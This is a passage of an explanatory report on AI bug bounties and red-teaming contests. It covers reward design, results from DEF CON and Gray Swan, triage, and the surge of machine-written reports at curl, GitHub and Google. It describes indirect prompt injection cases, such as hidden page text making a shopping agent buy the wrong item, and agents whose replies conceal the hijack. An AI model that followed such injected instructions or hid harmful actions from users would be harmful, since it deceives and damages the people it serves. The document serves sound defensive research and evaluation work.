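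Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws to more than four times their previous level, on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000. Exceptional critical flaws can still earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. One bonus multiplies the reward for a high-quality report, such as one with a reliable demonstration that helps engineers isolate the bug.

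Those rates apply only to security flaws. Safety flaws have separate scales:

| Programme and date of terms | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security, November 2026 | Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI security, November 2026 | Other critical flaw in a core product | $30,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI biological programme, July 2026 | Universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
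| Anthropic biological campaigns, results of January 2026 | Universal jailbreak | $25,000 to $35,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Severe, reproducible flaw with a suggested remedy | $7,500 |

A universal biological jailbreak can thus earn more than an ordinary critical security flaw, while the most serious agent hijack earns at most a quarter as much as that flaw. Actual payments for safety flaws have also been low. Soon after the safety programme opened, Quinn reported averages of $500 for safety reports and $590.95 for security reports. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the safety programme had rewarded six reports by June 2026, and its recent average was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, was that the products were already fairly robust, but it was also possible that too few people knew about the programme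 or that OpenAI was accepting too little.

The difference in maximum rewards is hard to justify for failures near the boundary between the two programmes. If an agent gives a user's private files to a stranger, the harm to the user is the same whether the attacker used a prompt or exploited a programming error. A participant who finds such a failure has a good reason to present it as unauthorised access and submit it to the security programme. OpenAI can reroute reports between the two, and its decision may change the reward by tens of thousands of dollars. Paying the same for the same harm would remove the reason to dispute where a report belongs.

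OpenAI also added bonus pools for newly launched features, which are the kind of short campaign that Maillart and colleagues recommended. Its new five-tier loyalty scheme goes against their advice to put recruitment first. Keeping experienced participants may still be worthwhile, because they found many of the best additional bugs at Google. However, they were responding to higher pay for those bugs, not to a reward for staying.

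OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports awaiting a decision, and promised to pay the difference on recent ones, going back 30 days. This is fair, and it discourages participants who suspect an increase is coming from withholding their findings until it arrives.

Higher pay may partly make up for a growing risk that someone else has already found the flaw. OpenAI's engineers use the company's own models to find vulnerabilities, and in the same week OpenAI was planning another internal search with an outside security company, Cathedral. The more flaws OpenAI finds this way, the more often an outsider's report will be a duplicate.

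### Four ways to pay, and how to game them

Suppose the shopping agent's owner has $10,000 for rewards and four people report attacks that cause unwanted purchases. Ana sends a new attack on Monday. On Tuesday Ben, who found the same weakness independently, sends seven rewordings of one attack that exploits it. Chloe sends an attack that was published a year ago and still works. Dev reports a second new weakness on Friday.

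| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for every working attack | $1,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $10,000 for the first discovery | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5,000 for each new weakness | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Leaderboard by number of attacks, with prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 | $1,667 | $5,000 | $1,667 | $1,667 |

Paying for every attack rewards Ben for his rewordings. Software bounty programs prevent this by paying once for each underlying weakness. Under Anthropic's security rules, for instance, several vulnerabilities with a single cause earn one bounty. The causes of jailbreaks are harder to tell apart. The owner could wait to see whether one repair stops all seven of Ben's attacks, but this delays everyone's payment, and the owner saves money by counting different weaknesses as one.

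A prize for the first discovery costs little and is easy to explain. OpenAI used one in its early biological campaigns, although its July 2026 terms mention no such condition. Once one participant has won, the others have no reason to continue, so the model's owner may never hear about a second weakness. Participants who aren't told that the prize has gone work for nothing and probably won't come back. The rule also encourages hoarding, because a participant who finds two universal jailbreaks can submit one and keep the other for the next model's campaign.

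Hoarding jailbreaks makes sense because old ones often work on new models. 0DIN, a company that buys AI flaws from outsiders, tested known jailbreaks on each new Claude model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counted 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. Someone with a good collection could try it on every release and earn a reward for each success without discovering anything new. The falling numbers suggest that this is getting harder.

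Paying only for new attacks deals with such collections. In 2024, Anthropic offered its $15,000 for "novel, universal" jailbreaks. But Chloe's old attack can still spend a customer's money, and she has no reason to report it. Other participants can disguise an old attack as a new one. The operator can also cheat, by falsely claiming that it already knew about a weakness. To avoid suspicion of this, it could publish a dated cryptographic fingerprint of each internal report. This string of characters reveals nothing about the report's contents but lets the operator prove later that the report existed.

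Leaderboards, which are more common in contests with a fixed prize pool, pay people according to rank. They suit participants who enjoy competing, but people quickly learn to game the scoring. If a serious hijack is worth ten points and a trivial one is worth one, eleven trivial ones beat one serious one. Participants can also hide their best attacks until the last hour so that rivals don't respond, or pass successful attacks to a friend's account. Someone who has fallen far behind may stop trying. Awarding points for separate weaknesses, weighted by harm, would help with the piling up of trivial attacks but not with the other problems.

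The least bad arrangement for a standing programme is probably a fixed sum for each separate weakness, set by the harm it could do. The operator could give most of it to the first finder and divide the rest among others who report the same weakness within a week. Ben would get something for his independent discovery, but nothing extra for six more wordings of the same attack. Friends could still tip each other off, but the money would come from the other finders, not the operator. A small separate payment for old attacks that still work would bring in reports like Chloe's.

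### What may not carry over from software

Neither of the two main studies covered generative models. Maillart and colleagues' data end in 2016, and Wang and colleagues deliberately ended theirs in 2024, before AI tools for finding bugs had spread. Those tools make good reports easier to produce, and bad ones even easier, so the same increase in rewards might now bring in far more machine-written reports.

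The low elasticity for ordinary bugs may be the result least likely to apply to generative AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants were already finding most of the easy bugs in Google's software, so higher rewards could not bring in many more. A model may have an almost unlimited supply of easy failures, because a person who finds one jailbreak can often reword it to produce others. An operator that triples its reward might get three times as many reports without learning about any additional weaknesses. The limit on how much one person can find in one programme may also be looser for the same reason.

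Each additional report may also be worth less. Google can fix a bug for good. But OpenAI argued in 2023 that a safety problem can take extensive research by specialists just to investigate, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. If a company can't fix the weakness behind a hundred jailbreaks, it gains little by buying another. The exceptions are failures with a definite fix.

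Effort may also be harder to reward fairly when flaws are difficult to find. During Anthropic's test of its final filters, about 1,736 hours of work produced a single high-risk flaw. If a $50,000 reward drew the same amount of work for each success, it would average about $29 an hour, but nearly everyone would earn nothing. Professionals who live on bounties may prefer finding ten bugs at $5,000 each to finding one at $50,000. Paying for partial success removes the risk of earning nothing, which a larger prize does not.

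Other findings probably carry over. An operator that raises every reward will still pay more for reports it would have received anyway, whatever kind of flaw they describe. A new model should also draw people away from an older one if its flaws are easier to find and the rewards are similar.

An operator could test the rest on its own programme by taking a dozen types of failure, doubling the rewards for six chosen at random, and counting the separate weaknesses that participants report in each group of six over six months. The comparison would overstate the benefit if people just switched from the lower-paying types to the higher-paying ones, so the operator should also check whether the total across all twelve types rose.

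## Running a time-limited contest

The operator of a time-limited contest has to settle the tasks, scoring and prizes before it opens, because changing the rules halfway through is unfair to people who have already competed under them. In a standing bounty, the operator can correct a badly written rule after the first few reports.

### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked large language models at an event organised by AI Village, SeedAI and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. In a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part.

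*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported that each participant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and that winners got an Nvidia graphics card. Participants attacked with words rather than code, which opened the event to people like the community college student in Michigan Public's (2023) report.

Participants submitted 2,702 conversations for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed uncover AI chatbots weaknesses* reported that 76% of submissions showing faulty maths succeeded, as did 61% of those with false geography and 45% of those with false legal information. Getting a chatbot to break its own rules was much harder. These percentages make the models look worse than they were, because people presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked, and there were about 61 messages for every submission. A wrong sum is also not much of an attack, and a developer could find one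 more cheaply with an ordinary test.

The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop concluded that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, but that a red-teaming industry for AI would be hard to build. The organisers later released the conversations in a dataset that OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* calls "semi-public".

AI Village changed the format in 2024. Participants had to find major flaws in a model rather than one-off jailbreaks, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, written by that year's grand prize winner. They reported flaws against the claims in the model's documentation (*To Err is AI*, 2024). CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the greater attention to process and rigour. But showing a pattern of failures takes longer than collecting a single bad answer,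 so this format suits patient participants better than casual visitors.

### Choosing targets and building a sandbox

Most of the later evidence comes from Gray Swan. Its agent challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with 22 models and $171,800 in prizes. A three-week contest on indirect prompt injection followed, with 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the second contest's results.

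The organiser's first job is to list what the agents must not do. In one of the agent challenge's 44 scenarios, a pharmaceutical sales agent was not allowed to charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin. To succeed, a participant had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. With thresholds this specific, there is little dispute about whether an attack worked. Each scenario in the injection contest specified a harmless task for the agent, the one place where the attacker could write, the harmful action and the criteria for success. The harmful action had to be close to the agent's normal work. For instance, an agent that sorts e-mail might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline.

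The agents then need a sandbox, a closed imitation of their normal surroundings where they can't do real damage. In the injection contest, agents that used tools received prepared data or data generated by another AI model. Coding agents worked on copies of real software projects, and agents that operate a screen worked on simple imitation websites.

How realistic the sandbox is may affect the results. Attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, which Gray Swan had built from transcripts of real coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this is because these scenarios looked more like the models' safety training material. If they are right, a crude sandbox makes an agent seem easier to hijack than it is. The owner of the shopping agent should therefore copy real shop pages rather than invent pages that contain only a price and a button.

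Organisers also hide the models' names. Participants who know which model they are attacking may concentrate on a company they dislike, or use attacks they have saved for that model. Gray Swan threatened to disqualify anyone who tried to identify a model, and the mobile industry association GSMA has a similar rule in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. In the injection contest, each participant saw a different set of random names in alphabetical order, so the model at the top of the list varied from person to person. Participants could choose their targets freely, but between 130 and 160 participants still attacked most of the models.

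### Waves and prizes

Gray Swan released the 2025 tasks in four waves, one each Saturday. Its official rules, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, explain that this gave latecomers a chance to win. It also gave people who had finished the early tasks a reason to come back.

Organisers can also add new models in waves, but this makes the models harder to compare. OpenAI's o3 was added near the end of the agent challenge and was tested in 13,958 chats, compared with 118,905 for the most heavily tested model. Participants had weeks of practice by then, which may have raised the success rate against o3. An organiser that wants to compare models should enter them all at the start and add only tasks later. The injection contest opened with a wave of four tasks that Gray Swan left out of its reported results. A round like that can reveal faults in the scoring before much prize money depends on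 it.

The $171,800 was divided as follows:

| Prize | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leaderboards for the most successes | $86,000 |
| Equal payments for each success, up to a limit | $45,000 |
| First to achieve all of a wave's target behaviours on one model | $25,800 |
| Harmless requests that a model refused | $10,000 |
| Newcomers' first successes | $5,000 |

Each participant could count only one success per model and behaviour, so they could not earn more by rewording an attack. The $10,000 for refusals was a sensible addition, because an agent that refuses to buy anything is very hard to hijack but useless to a shopper.

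The top five participants on the leaderboard all had 924 successes, probably the maximum possible, so speed decided their order. The person in fourth place earned the most overall, $9,262, thanks to the other prizes. In total, 161 people won a prize, about one in twelve participants.

Microsoft ran a smaller contest on an e-mail assistant, with $10,000 in prizes, from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes bonus points for being among the first teams to solve a level and for solving levels that few other teams solved. The second bonus is worth copying because the owner's staff have probably missed any attack on the shopping agent that only one team in a hundred can find.

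Some rules protect the organiser. Gray Swan allows one account per person, bars its own employees from winning, and takes a permanent licence to use and share every entry. Participants in the agent challenge had to write their attacks by hand and keep them private until 30 days after it ended. Most of the harmful text had to come from the model rather than the participant.

### Judges and appeals

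Nobody could review 1.8 million attempts by hand, so large contests need automated judges. The injection contest used two. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as changing a particular file. Then an AI model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to exceed 7. The AI judge did not receive the attacker's text, which made it harder for an attack to fool both the agent and the judge. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the AI model.

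The program is the more trustworthy judge, since the agent either took the action or did not. The AI judge's pass mark came from lessons in earlier contests, and Dziemian and colleagues did not check it against the new data. Participants submitted 67,634 attacks and the judges accepted 8,648. If the judges wrongly accepted even 1% of the attacks that deserved to fail, about 600 of those successes would be false.

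People did more of the checking in the 2025 challenge. According to Gray Swan (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute helped to calibrate the automated judge and handled every appeal. The US government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) was a co-judge. Participants got an instant automated verdict and could ask for a human review if they disagreed. In a smaller contest that year, described in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, people reviewed disputed entries only after the contest had closed. This is cheaper, but participants may waste days building on an attack that the judge has wrongly rejected. GSMA allows no correspondence about its decisions.

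Appeals only catch successful attacks that were wrongly marked as failures, because participants have no reason to contest a win. An organiser should therefore also have people check a random sample of the attacks marked as successes. If they check 200 and find none wrong, the organiser can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all the marked successes are false.

The judge's decisions should also match those of people who have not seen its verdicts. The AI developer Reflection checked this for its own safety tests (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Three people independently labelled each of 600 model answers by whether the model had refused, and an AI judge agreed with the majority on 91.5% of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the people's agreement with one another was only 0.6 when they used fine categories, and 0.8 when refusing and changing the subject counted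 as the same thing. A contest rule with fewer categories should similarly produce fewer disputes.

Another weakness of the injection contest was that Gray Swan could judge each attack only once. When it later reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, as few as about half worked again. The shopping agent's owner can't rerun everything either, but it could rerun the attacks that win large prizes.

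### What the 2025 challenge found

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Each success was a policy violation, such as giving out another patient's medical records or making a forbidden payment. Prize money came to about $2.77 per success. Participants repeatedly got every model to show every target behaviour it was tested for.

The attack success rate, successful attacks divided by attempts, was 3.4% overall. It ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the challenge, gives an overall rate of 12.7%, but it counts each user session as an attempt instead of each chat, and a session can evidently contain several chats. By that measure, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for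 attacks typed directly to the agent.

Larger models were not reliably safer, and neither were models that reasoned for longer:

| Model | Success rate | Compared with | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.41% | GPT-4.5, about ten times larger | 2.58% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 6.49% | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 5.89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.61% | The same model with extended reasoning | 1.47% |
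| o3-mini | 4.23% | The same model with more reasoning | 4.75% |

More capable models tended to be a little more robust, with many exceptions. The developer mattered more, since Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates.

Many attacks also worked on models other than the one a participant had attacked. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the organisers, put the rate of transfer between models at roughly 15% to 50%. Attacks that had beaten a robust model were the most likely to work on other models, and models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses. One attack, with only the harmful request changed, worked on 58% of the behaviours tested with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B.

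Gray Swan selected 4,700 of the best attacks as a benchmark, filtering them with a stricter AI judge, and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on nearly all behaviours for most models, including two that had not been in the contest. An attacker with a good collection of attacks therefore needs far fewer tries than one would expect from the contest's 3.4% success rate.

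### Hijacks that leave no trace in the reply

In the injection contest, an attack counted only if it hijacked the agent and the agent's final reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. For example, an attack that made a shopping agent buy tulips for a user who had asked for roses could count if the reply mentioned only the roses, but would fail if the agent reported buying tulips.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 met both conditions. The success rate was 4.82% for agents that used tools, 3.13% for those operating a screen and 2.51% for coding agents. Across models, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

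Those rates exclude hijacks that the agent revealed in its reply. The table shows the two conditions separately for four models. The first column for the Claude models is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Attempts that caused the harmful action | Share of those with an acceptable reply | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 16% | About 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 3% | 42% | 1.3% |
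| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 3% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

Opus was hijacked about four times as often as its attack success rate suggests, although in most of those cases a careful user could have noticed from the reply. Gemini's reply hid the hijack about half the time. No real users took part, so the contest did not measure how many people would notice. Some would miss a clear warning, and others would see the unwanted purchase in their order history even if the reply hid it.

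Conditions in the contest mostly favoured the attackers. They could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action to aim for. Gray Swan also asked companies to turn off their extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. Ten of the 13 models also ran without extended reasoning. As in the earlier challenge, capability had little to do with robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of hard science questions, but attacks on Kimi succeeded 4.8% of the time, little more than half the rate for Gemini.

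For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. But many of those attacks were nearly the same. One participant submitted 63 almost identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. More attacks are also not always more useful to a developer. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a small test in which an agent retrained on 7,132 automated attacks was easier to hijack than one retrained on 4,282 from another tool, perhaps because so many of the 7,132 were rewordings.

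Gray Swan then built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and behaviour. When it ran them on every model, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on other models, but none of those that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. An organiser with a limited budget might therefore offer the biggest prizes for attacks on its most robust model, since those are the most likely to reveal weaknesses in the others.

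The benchmark also offered some evidence of progress. Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage because it had not been in the contest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had been a target when participants wrote the attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt to each new defence. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026 before its largest one yet.

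### The $300,000 contest

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan opened a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Its previous large contest, the *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), offered $100,000 for attacks through coding agents. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November. Reflection said the contest would last three weeks and use "production agent harnesses", the software that lets a model use tools in a finished product. Using these harnesses should make the results more relevant to customers than those of earlier contests.

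It also makes the sandbox more important, because a capable agent might escape it and do real damage. Gray Swan attacks its own test environments before use and has outside firms do the same. During the contest, it monitors the agents for signs of escape, such as the use of a previously unknown software flaw. The public can attack only models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan sometimes uses models without safeguards in private contests, where it vets participants and has them sign confidentiality agreements.

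A human participant must also operate each agent being tested. Gray Swan bars participants from this and later contests if they ignore an agent that is doing something it shouldn't. The rule means someone can stop the agent early, but a participant close to winning $10,000 may be slow to do so, so the organiser still needs its own monitoring and a way to shut down any agent immediately.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people were now able and willing to do this work. In the company's first contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the strongest chatbots within about a day. The best of them was a lawyer from Melbourne. Agents are harder to attack, and setting up the tests takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had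 not worked to keep people interested. The injection contest drew less than a quarter as many participants as the 2025 challenge, but it was also shorter and paid much less.

Gray Swan now runs beginners' challenges all year, issues training certificates and invites the best performers to do paid testing. Fredrikson thought an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. A company planning its first contest may find it easier to pay for access to an existing community like this than to recruit its own, especially if its agent is not well known enough to attract participants.

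No results from the $300,000 contest were public by early December 2026.

### When the tested companies pay

The companies whose models are attacked supply much of the prize money in these contests, and some help design them. Anthropic proposed the injection contest and made suggestions about its design and the paper. Meta helped develop the scenarios. OpenAI commented on the paper, and employees of all three companies are among its authors. Gray Swan also tests unreleased models for several of these companies, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them.

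The results don't look rigged. Anthropic's Opus was the most robust model in the contest that Anthropic had proposed, but Claude models had also done best in 2025, under different rules. Amazon helped design the injection scenarios, yet 51% of the benchmark attacks succeeded against its Nova 1 Premier. Random model names make it hard for participants to favour a sponsor, and a program that checks for a forbidden action applies the same test to every model. The British and American government testers also commented on the scoring.

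Sponsors can influence what the public learns from a contest. At the developers' request, Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models in the 2025 challenge anonymous. Attacks on those seven succeeded between 2.99% and 4.64% of the time, so they were not the worst performers, but a customer choosing between agents can't use a result for a model identified only as "Model Spica". Before the contest, sponsors should have to agree to let their results be published, or at least agree to a publication date. A company can also benefit from taking part before anyone knows how it did. Reflection lists the $300,000 contest among the outside evaluations of its Beam model, but gives no results from it.

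Sponsorship can also decide who receives the attacks. After the 2025 challenge, sponsoring developers got the full set, including attacks on their competitors' models. After the injection contest, each partner company got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI and the AI Security Institute received the full set. Gray Swan published its testing software but only 95 attacks on Qwen, none of which had worked on a closed model. Microsoft, by contrast, released the data from its e-mail contest openly, as *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes.

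The shopping agent's owner would be the sponsor, the organiser and the company under test. It could let an outsider decide appeals, and it could announce in advance when it will publish the success rate. It should also arrange to tell the model's supplier about any attack that works because of the underlying model, since the supplier may have thousands of other customers with the same problem.

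## Sorting the reports that arrive

In a contest, software can judge most attacks because the organiser chose the tasks in advance. A standing bounty gets reports about whatever participants find, so somebody has to work out whether each one is true, new and serious.

### One report, step by step

Suppose a participant reports that hidden text on a florist's page made the shopping agent buy tulips for a user who had asked for roses. The triager reruns the attack in new sessions on test accounts and counts how often it works. She also runs the same request without the hidden text. If the agent still sometimes buys tulips, it has a problem that the hidden text doesn't explain.

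She records exactly what she tested, including the model version, the agent's hidden instructions, the randomness setting, the tools and the filters. Otherwise, if the attack fails a week later, she can't tell whether someone has fixed the flaw or the supplier has updated the model. HackerOne advises operators to announce emergency changes with a time and version number, so participants know what they are attacking.

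Filter settings can matter as much as the model. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a separate filter attached. While reviewing the reports, the judges found that the filter was more permissive than they had expected. When it caught a harmful request, it told the model to refuse instead of blocking the answer, which made jailbreaks easier. According to *To Err is AI*, the event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their failed attempts.

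The triager must then decide whether a report shows one odd answer or a pattern. The DEF CON judges quickly checked each of their 200 reports and fully reviewed only those that passed. They sent most back after the quick check, usually because the report gave a single example of a known kind of failure. During the first day they began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic failures. They then received so many one-prompt jailbreaks that by evening they had stopped paying $50 for those. But the small payments had kept one security engineer participating, and he eventually earned $2,350, mostly for more systematic work. Limiting the number of small payments per person would probably have kept him interested without rewarding mass-produced reports.

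The triager next checks for duplicates. According to Wang and colleagues, Google treats two bugs as duplicates if they share an underlying problem, and a single report can produce several bugs for different product teams. For the shopping agent, the triager has to look for the shared problem by experiment. She can move each attack's hidden text from the page to a product review, for example, or switch off one filter at a time. If two attacks stop working under the same changes, she can provisionally group them, but she should keep both for retesting because they may need separate repairs.

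Finally, she rates the severity and assigns the report to one named person. In the tulip case, this could be the engineer who controls the payment tool, the one who controls how the agent reads web pages, or a contact at the model's supplier. It makes sense to choose whoever can stop the unwanted purchases soonest, even if the deeper weakness is in the model.

### Rating severity

CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws, is poorly suited to harmful answers but works for some other AI flaws. The bounty platform Intigriti gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal another customer's order, which CVSS can score as an ordinary loss of confidentiality.

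In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied CVSS and three other scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model theft. The scores varied little across attacks, so they would not help much in deciding which report to handle first. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because three language models did the scoring and the researchers averaged the results, which tends to make scores more alike, but they also checked the models' reasoning. Systems with broader factors separated the attacks better than those with rigid categories, such as CVSS. The researchers called for new measures designed for language models but did not supply one.

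Microsoft had already published its own scale in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). In the current version, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the victim clicking anything. If the victim has to click, the rating is one level lower. The rating for attacks that extract information depends on how confidential the information is. Discovering that somebody's record was in a confidential training set is "moderate", while reconstructing the record is "important".

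Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating. It decides only whether a report is in scope, based partly on how detailed the answer is and whether the information is publicly available. A triager with a queue also needs a way to rank reports, because an insult and a weapon recipe could both be in scope. She could use a short list of example answers, ranked by the harm they could do and how much the model added to what a search engine would provide. The list won't settle every case. The DEF CON judges found that whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, or on the user's culture.

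### What happened to curl

The best-documented case of machine-written reports overwhelming a software project is curl, a free program for transferring data that has many billions of installations. The project, which has a seven-member security team, opened a bounty in April 2019. For years about 15% of the reports it received described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, put much of the blame on "AI slop", meaning machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist. One report, which he later showed in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a crash in a function that curl did not contain. Maintainers could dismiss an obviously bad report in minutes, but a long and plausible one took much more work. Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or at least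 1.5 hours of work in total. At that minimum, the team would spend 30 hours for each real vulnerability at a 5% success rate, compared with 10 hours at 15%.

The curl bounty ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg hoped that without money people would have less reason to invent flaws. But HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise in reports at other open-source projects that paid, including Ruby and Rails, so money could not have been the whole explanation.

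The worthless reports did nearly disappear that spring. It is hard to know how much the decision contributed, because AI tools were also improving. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they too were getting more and better reports. By April, curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025 and confirming 15% to 16% of them, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). That works out at about six times as many real vulnerabilities a week, all of which needed fixing.

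curl's exhausted maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The pause did not affect existing customers, and no worried company bought a support contract to get help during it. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

In October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days in a row. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but saw no way to avoid it.

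In a single e-mail in November, Anthropic's automated scanner, which curl had asked to join, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Almost two weeks later, eleven of the reports were still waiting. Filtering out worthless reports would have done little to solve this newer problem, since 41 of the 45 pointed to something that needed fixing.

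### GitHub and Google

GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its public bounty but paid uninvited participants less. It first asked participants for working demonstrations and told them to check AI output before submitting it. GitHub (2026) then announced a permanent invitation-only programme alongside the public one, for reports submitted from 27 July.

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward |
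|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Participants qualify for the higher rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub said it wanted to reduce noise and give its best participants faster answers, but it published no figures on how many reports it received or how many were valid. Critical flaws previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more in the public programme, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A newcomer who finds one now gets $10,000 and an invitation to the VIP programme, which pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw.

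In March 2026, Google was receiving reports to its open-source bounty that contained made-up explanations of how to trigger a flaw, so it began asking for better evidence, such as a reproduction in its own testing system (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). The stricter requirement was evidently not enough, because from 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that bounty, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

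The freeze is narrower than some headlines suggested. Google still accepts reports about the project's supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the software, and its other bounties remain open. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The rewards had ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

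Google's description seems to contradict Stenberg, who wrote three weeks later in *ignore the slop* (2026) that worthless reports were practically gone. This may be because Google still offered money and curl did not, or because the two counted reports differently. Most of the scanner's findings in November were real bugs mislabeled as vulnerabilities. A bounty program that pays only for vulnerabilities could count all of those as invalid, while curl's maintainers would fix them. Google released no numbers that would settle this.

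The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also paused its payments in 2026. HackerOne, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*, explained that bugs were being found faster than open-source projects could fix them. This problem differs from the one Google complained about and needs different remedies.

### What a valid report costs

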